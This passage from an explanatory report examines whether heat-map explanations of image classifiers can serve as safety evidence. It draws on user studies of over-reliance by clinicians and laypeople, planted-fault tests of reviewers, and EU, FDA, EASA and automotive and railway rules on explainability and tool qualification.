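| ProtoPNet | 46.4% | 26.8% |
| ProtoTree | 37.2% | 34.0% |

The last three are designed to be interpretable. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with typical parts of training images, as Rudin recommends for images. People still believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method.

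In a harder task, participants saw four possible predictions, each with its own explanation, and tried to pick the correct one. With Grad-CAM, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong, while guessing would give 25%. The maps therefore helped mainly when the network had made no error to correct. When participants instead had to pick the class the network had chosen, they succeeded 69.2% of the time when the network was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. Both rates are well above guessing, so the maps conveyed something about the network.

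*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hides the similarity scores that prototype models use, which may have disadvantaged ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. Bird experts might also have done better than HIVE's participants. The results bear more directly on users than on assessors, because recognizing a wrong prediction is different from recognizing an inappropriate feature.

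### Clinicians with a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran a randomised trial, published in *JAMA* in 2023, to test whether heat maps protect clinicians from a defective model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the trial. The 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read case descriptions, including chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure and made diagnoses. Some of the model predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

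Without any AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models' maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as bones outside the lungs, so signs of the bias were visible. Yet the maps recovered only about 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, a change that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The maps may therefore have lowered accuracy further or recovered more than half of the loss.

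The trial is weaker evidence about assessors than about clinicians, because each clinician saw only three cases with biased predictions, whereas an assessor who looked at 300 maps would see highlighted bones repeatedly.

Other studies of doctors have found small or uncertain benefits. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a saliency map as well, but the last increase was not significant. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a more favourable result, with three radiologists improving from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw Grad-CAM maps. However, they had already read every scan once without the maps, so the second reading may explain part of the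 gain.

The largest recent study is by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles, with an AI that was right on ten of each person's 12 images. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw the AI's advice:

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
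|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction and Grad-CAM map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction and text from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. The 153 primary care physicians in a second experiment were less affected by the AI's errors, but they benefited most from seeing the prediction without an explanation.

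### Why reviewers go wrong

One cause is confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for existing beliefs. A reviewer who expects a network to look at the lungs may take a vague hot spot near the lungs as evidence that it does. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites an experiment in which pathologists estimated how much of a sample was tumour. When the AI's figure matched a pathologist's mistaken estimate, it reinforced the mistake.

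Apparent support for a wrong answer can also lead reviewers to abandon a correct judgement. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before and after seeing a language model's answer with citations. When the physician was right and the model wrong, physicians who saw no support in the citations kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a citation supported the model kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The researchers did not assign this support at random, so some physicians may have seen support in the citations because the answer had already persuaded them. The assistance still raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

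The mere presence of an explanation can also raise trust. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants became more confident after seeing explanations, but their accuracy was 48.8%, compared with 49.8% when they saw only the prediction. A radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that a heat map "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw", though only a faithful heat map shows what the model saw.

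Experts may also disagree about what a good explanation is. In Xu and colleagues' study, three dermatologists rated explanations for correctness and for how well they supported a diagnosis. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.42 for correctness and 0.37 for diagnostic support, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no judgement with both answers equally common, a kappa of 0.42 would mean that two experts agree 71% of the time. If a company consulted only one expert, the verdict could depend on which expert it chose.

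Some of this disagreement may come from an unclear task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that whether a feature is spurious depends on the task and its intended solution. A chest drain is a shortcut if the task is to find untreated collapsed lungs, but a sensible clue if the task is to find treated ones in an archive.

### Rejecting a sound model

Reviewers can also reject a valid feature because it is unfamiliar. For example, the network described earlier measures an empty corner of the X-ray to correct for overexposure. Suppose this correction raises the share of pneumonias the network flags from 88% to 91%. If a reviewer insisted on removing it, the network would fall below the company's 90% requirement, and more patients would wait for treatment.

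Testers in the dog-breed study probably made this error. They scored the sound model more than a point lower with Integrated Gradients than with the plain gradient, although only the maps differed. They seem to have marked it down for how its explanations looked. In the physicians' study, there were 50 cases in which the language model was right, the physician was wrong, and the physician saw no support in the citations. Physicians accepted the correct answer in only 17 of them.

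Telling reviewers to be more suspicious may just make them reject correct explanations instead of accepting wrong ones. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that, in an art task, people who performed better under misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct, with a correlation of −0.42. Some of them were probably more sceptical of all advice rather than better at telling good advice from bad.

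### Writing down the expected features first

Before anyone draws a map, the X-ray company could ask several radiologists to list which features the network should use, which it should not, and which they are unsure about. This would stop the reviewers from adjusting their standards to fit the maps. But the company should not automatically reject unexpected features. An engineer could investigate an unfamiliar feature by changing it in the image and checking whether it still helps the network on patients from other hospitals.

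The evidence for this remedy is indirect, because it comes from people diagnosing patients rather than judging a model's features. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people to make their own diagnosis first or see the AI's suggestion first. When the AI was wrong, both members of the public and physicians did worse if they had seen its suggestion first. The pathologists' errors also show that forming an opinion first offers no protection when the AI agrees with a mistake in that opinion. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) notes that designs that force people to think analytically reduce over-reliance but are less usable. An assessor can probably tolerate that more easily than a busy clinician.

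### Automated checks against marked regions

A program can compare every heat map with regions that experts have marked, using the same rule each time, and the company can fix that rule in advance. It is less clear whether a good match means a correct output. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* found that four algorithms for diagnosing bowel polyps were more accurate when the heat map covered more of the polyp.

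*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reported a less encouraging result for X-rays, where the maps changed between hospitals but did not identify the classifiers' errors. The relation between a map's plausibility and the output's correctness varied by hospital, and for one type of network it reversed. A rule tuned at hospital A to judge outputs by their maps' plausibility could therefore favor incorrect outputs at hospital C.

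The X-ray study also identifies a mathematical problem with class activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM. Many networks compute the score for a class by averaging each of their final grids, A₁, A₂ and so on, over all cells, then adding up the averages with weights w₁, w₂ and so on. The map adds up the same grids with the same weights before averaging:

map = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …
score = average of the map's cells (plus a constant, in some networks)

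If a map has four cells with values 6, 2, 0 and 0, the score is their average, 2. A strong map therefore gives the same information as a high score, and only the location of the hot spots could add more.

Automated checks do not predict human judgement either. In the bird studies, Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a Grad-CAM map matched the marked object and how confident people were in the prediction.

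### Mixing in deliberately flawed models

The most direct way to test how reliable reviewers are is to give them models with known faults without revealing the faults. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two such designs. In one, people judge a model with a planted fault, while a control group sees its predictions without explanations. In the other, people choose between a faulty and a fault-free model with similar test scores. Researchers have also planted faults in the explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians unknowingly received shuffled explanations in ten cases.

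Suppose the X-ray company trains 20 networks with planted shortcuts and 40 sound ones, and mixes them with the network it wants to deploy. A reviewer sees the maps for each and rejects 14 of the 20 shortcut networks and 6 of the 40 sound ones:

- Detection rate: 14 / 20 = 70%
- False-alarm rate: 6 / 40 = 15%

The company needs both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejected every network would have a perfect detection rate. The earlier calculation about clean maps had to assume these two rates. With the figures given here, a 20% doubt would fall to about 8%. The participants who judged bird predictions with Grad-CAM had a detection rate of 33% and a false-alarm rate of 28%.

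With so few networks, the estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88% for the detection rate and from about 6% to 30% for the false-alarm rate. Even if the reviewer had caught all 20 shortcuts, the company could say with 95% confidence only that the detection rate was above 86%. Showing more maps from the same 20 networks would not make the estimates more precise, because the reviewer judges networks, not single maps.

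The 70% also depends on both the explanation method and the reviewer. Suppose the maps reveal the shortcut in only 16 of the 20 networks, and the reviewer catches 14 of those. A perfect reviewer would raise the detection rate to 80%, while perfect maps would raise it to about 88% with the same reviewer, so the company should improve the maps first.

A second group of reviewers should see the predictions without the maps. If they also reject 14 of the 20, the maps did not help the first group. The shortcut networks should therefore be as accurate as the sound ones on the images shown. Otherwise, reviewers will reject them for their wrong answers, as the dog-breed testers did with the obviously faulty models.

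The rates apply only to faults like the planted ones, which cannot include shortcuts that nobody has imagined. Reviewers may also be more suspicious than usual if they know that a third of the networks are faulty. Finally, an average detection rate can hide poor performance on one type of fault. If ten of the planted shortcuts were bright markers and ten were faint scanner grain, a reviewer who caught every marker but missed six of the ten grain shortcuts would still have a detection rate of 70%.

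## What do regulators and standards ask of explanations?

Laws and standards call for explanations to show that a model is sound, to help the person using it, and to find out what happened after an accident. The heat maps that the X-ray company offers as evidence for G3, the claim that the output depends on the lungs, serve only the first purpose. In the wording of these documents, "shall" creates a duty, "should" makes a recommendation, and "can" only mentions an option. By early December 2026, the European Union had enacted duties to inform users, but most of these duties did not yet apply. Its aviation regulator had recommended explanations as support for safety evidence, but only in non-binding guidance.

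### Duties to inform under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law that entered into force on 1 August 2024, though its provisions apply from different dates. As adopted, Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as hospital C. The instructions for use must also describe the system's technical means of explaining its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider can comply without supplying an explanation method. Article 15 separately covers accuracy and robustness.

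The X-ray company could meet much of its duty to inform by telling hospital C that the classifier performs badly on scans without a marker, but the classifier would still miss the pneumonias. If the company cited Article 13 as its reason for filing heat maps under G3, it would be treating a duty to inform users as a test of safety.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring. *Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) points out that data-protection law in both the EU and the UK also upholds a right to an explanation of automated decisions with significant effects. In the UK, the ICO's guidance *What goes into an explanation?* separates explanations of how an organisation governs its system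 from explanations of what happened in a particular decision. A bank could explain a refusal well enough for the applicant to contest it while revealing little about the model's other decisions.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The main dates are now:

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 50: informing people about AI systems and marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 |
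| Marking duty for generators already on the market before then | 2 December 2026 |
| Article 86: right to an explanation | 2 August 2026, though probably with little effect yet |
| High-risk duties, including Article 13, for uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for products in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The law firm briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes transparency as the main new compliance focus for August 2026. This refers to Article 50, which does not address whether a classifier uses the right features. Article 86 was not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

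The X-ray company might avoid the high-risk duties for longer, because the duties will apply to a medical device on the market before 2 August 2028 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Aircraft, cars and trains come under a different part of Annex I. The European Union describes AI systems in such products as "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the Act. Sector laws will incorporate corresponding requirements, so a carmaker cannot determine its obligations from Article 13 alone.

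### Medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out many of its expectations in nonbinding guidance. The three parts of its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software concern whether the output is associated with the patient's condition, whether the software processes its inputs correctly, and whether the output achieves its purpose in clinical care. The ventilator argument adapted these parts as goals. A manufacturer can provide evidence on all three without explaining why the model produces a given output.

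In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, published joint principles on transparency for machine-learning devices. The principles cover communicating a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. Much like "where applicable" in the AI Act, "when available" allows a manufacturer whose network nobody can explain to follow the principles by reporting how well it performs and for which patients. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software also treats transparency mainly as communication with users, through labelling and interface design.

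This approach suits the radiologist at hospital C, who needs to know when to distrust a flag. But an assessor examining G3 needs to know how often the heat maps would have missed a shortcut, and a well-written label does not show this.

### Two kinds of explainability in aviation

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, separates the purposes more clearly. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, contains 19 objectives on explainability, nearly all of them worded as things that the applicant "should" do. They fall into two groups:

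| | Development and post-operation | Operational |
|---|---|---|
| For whom | Engineers, certification authorities, safety investigators | Pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers |
| Purpose | Supporting assurance of the model; reconstructing events | Helping people work with the system |
| Objectives | EXP-01 to EXP-09 | EXP-10 to EXP-19 |
| Fully autonomous system with no user | Still needed | Not needed |

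The distinction matters in the last row, where nobody reads explanations in flight. The duty to help the user no longer applies there, but the need for evidence that the model is sound is greatest.

The developers' group contains something close to G3. Under EXP-02, explanations should support at least three goals: strengthening the link between input and output, detecting residual bias, and the "absence of unintended behaviours". But under EXP-03, the applicant need only identify and document methods that satisfy the stated needs. EASA lists saliency maps and local approximations among the possible methods, calls this material "illustrative at this point in time", and does not ask for a method's miss rate.

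EASA also limits how far an applicant can rely on explanations. It considers explainability "impractical" without learning assurance, its term for the controls on data, training and verification. An applicant therefore could not offer heat maps in place of test results.

For investigators, EASA asks mainly for records. EXP-09 calls for the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. After an accident, the data should be enough to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. These records are more useful than a stored heat map because an investigator with the original inputs and the same version of the network can change one input at a time and see whether the output changes.

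For users, an explanation should be clear, relevant to the task, suitably detailed and available at the right time. EASA counts an explanation as relevant if it lets the user judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. The experiments with clinicians and bird photographs suggest that this condition is hard to meet, since people often accepted wrong outputs that came with explanations. EASA also suggests that users who trust the system might accept less detail, but some of these users may be the ones who rely on it too much.

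EXP-17 comes closest to requiring faithfulness. The applicant "should ensure the validity of the specified explanation" for each output relevant to the user's task. EASA suggests means of compliance for most neighbouring objectives but not for this one, so applicants have no agreed way to demonstrate validity and no threshold to meet. EXP-17 also belongs to the operational group. It protects pilots from misleading explanations, but no equivalent objective covers the explanations engineers submit as evidence.

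The same paper sets stricter objectives for another kind of surrogate, a learned model that replaces a slow physics simulation. The applicant should establish the accuracy and fidelity of the original simulation, then document and mitigate the uncertainty that the surrogate adds. EASA wants the surrogate's accuracy to match the simulation's credibility, or the applicant to compensate for the difference. A decision tree that imitates a neural network in a safety case raises the same concern, but these objectives were not written for it.

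### Aviation rules still in draft

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second notice, due in 2026, would apply this framework to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds advanced automation and further AI techniques (EASA, 2026). Comments were open until 12 August.

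The industry standard has also been delayed. ED-324, a process standard for developing and certifying aviation products that use AI, was due at the end of 2024. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives December 2026 as the new target.

In a paper presented to aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) suggests questions for regulators to ask applicants. The questions on safety and AI assurance cover validation evidence, unusual conditions, datasets, generalisation and robustness. Explanations appear only in the questions on the human role, alongside alerts, override and training.

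Some researchers want explanations to do more. *Explainable AI* (2026) proposes them as a "pathway to formal certification" and compares them to structural inspection, because they could reveal whether a model relies on physically meaningful features. The comparison is good, but it sets a high standard. Inspectors check an ultrasonic probe on a metal block with flaws of known size before they use it to look for cracks. An engineer would similarly have to check a heat-map method on networks known to rely on shortcuts.

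### Roads and railways

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification published in 2024, supplements it for AI. In *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, Thomas and Conrad (2025) say ISO/PAS 8800 covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors or random hardware faults. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

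UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around the safety case. Developers can choose their technology and much of their evidence, but are expected to justify their choices. A developer may therefore include explanations as evidence, but an assessor can reject them if the developer has not shown that they support the claim.

EN 50716, the 2023 European standard for railway software, mentions AI but gives no guidance on when engineers may use it or how to certify it. Thomas and Conrad expect the rail industry to adapt methods from cars and aviation over the coming years.

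They also propose using explanations to support the soundness of the model directly. Engineers would first divide a train's operating conditions into very small, precisely described sets, such as a person on a curved track at dusk in rain. For each set, they would specify the required behaviour and collect examples. Explanation methods would then identify which parts of the network contribute to meeting that requirement. This could partly restore the traceability that neural networks lack.

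The difficulty is showing that the parts a trace identifies are the ones that matter, and that none are missing. For example, a trace of the melanoma network that included only its "red skin" neurons would have been incomplete. To test a trace, the railway's engineers could disable the listed parts and check that detection fails in those conditions, then disable other parts of similar size and check that detection still works.

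Even with these measures, Thomas and Conrad expect a learned component to reach only the lower levels of safety integrity on its own. For most safety-critical uses, they would add conventional checks, dissimilar networks or monitoring during operation.

### Qualifying an explanation method as a tool

Engineers already have procedures for deciding how far to trust software that produces evidence about other software. In aviation, DO-178C requires developers to qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. Qualification means showing that the tool is fit for that particular use. A companion standard, DO-330, known in Europe as ED-215, defines five levels of rigour, with level 1 the strictest. For the most critical software, the levels are:

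| What the tool does | Example | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft's software, so it could insert an error | Code generator | 1 |
| Automates a check, and its result justifies dropping or reducing another step | Proof tool that replaces some tests | 4 |
| Automates a check, so it could fail to detect an error | Tool that measures test coverage | 5 |

A heat-map method can fail to reveal an error in a network, but it cannot insert one. Under the aviation scheme, the method would be at level 5 if the X-ray company used the maps in addition to all its other checks. If the company cited the same maps, when clean, as a reason to skip testing at a new hospital, the method would move up to level 4 because the company would be relying on them more.

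ISO 26262 has a similar scheme for cars. Engineers ask whether a faulty tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and then how likely they are to notice the tool's mistake. If they would very probably notice it, the tool needs no qualification.

How strictly a heat map method must be qualified depends on what its maps show. Engineers would probably notice a wrongly highlighted marker when they covered it and reran the network, but later steps may not catch a marker that the map missed. The method therefore needs the strictest qualification for clean maps, which highlight no markers and are the ones a company would file in its safety case.

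In its September paper, EASA applies the same principle to AI-based tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may not need qualification if someone "fully and independently" verifies its outputs. If an organisation relies on an unverified output in a safety-related activity, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA does not mention explanation methods here, but the same reasoning would apply to an AI-based explainer whose unverified output supports a safety claim.

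The analogy has a weak point, because tool qualification mostly checks that a program meets its specification. That works for a coverage tool, since a test either executed a line of code or did not. An explanation program can be free of bugs and still mislead, as Guided Backprop did in the test with randomised weights.

*Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023), a talk on automated driving, lists three conditions for a method that produces evidence. The method has to be appropriate, meaning that in theory it measures what is needed, and it has to be known to work and be correctly applied. The first condition requires an argument about what the method's scores mean. Comparing the method with known answers addresses the second, and checking the program mainly addresses the third.

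ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 technical specification on explainability, can help engineers evaluate explanations. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025) summarises it as describing approaches and methods that "can be used" to meet stakeholders' objectives, which suggests that they are optional. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025), adds that the document covers how to evaluate explanations and their role in verification. It recommends the specification to auditors who assess whether explanations are sufficient for "compliance, safety and fairness". These are separate judgements, and an explanation that satisfies a duty to inform may still be poor evidence of safety.

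To qualify its heat maps, the X-ray company would have to write the missing criterion. The criterion might require the method to expose at least 90% of shortcuts that change the output by 0.2 or more when erased. To show this with 95% confidence, the company would have to test the method on 29 networks, each with a different planted shortcut, and the method would have to expose all 29.

An aviation developer can often reuse a qualified tool on the next project if its use and operating environment stay the same. The X-ray company would be less able to do this, because an explanation method's faithfulness can differ between networks. After retraining the classifier, the company would have to show that the earlier results still applied or repeat at least some of the tests.
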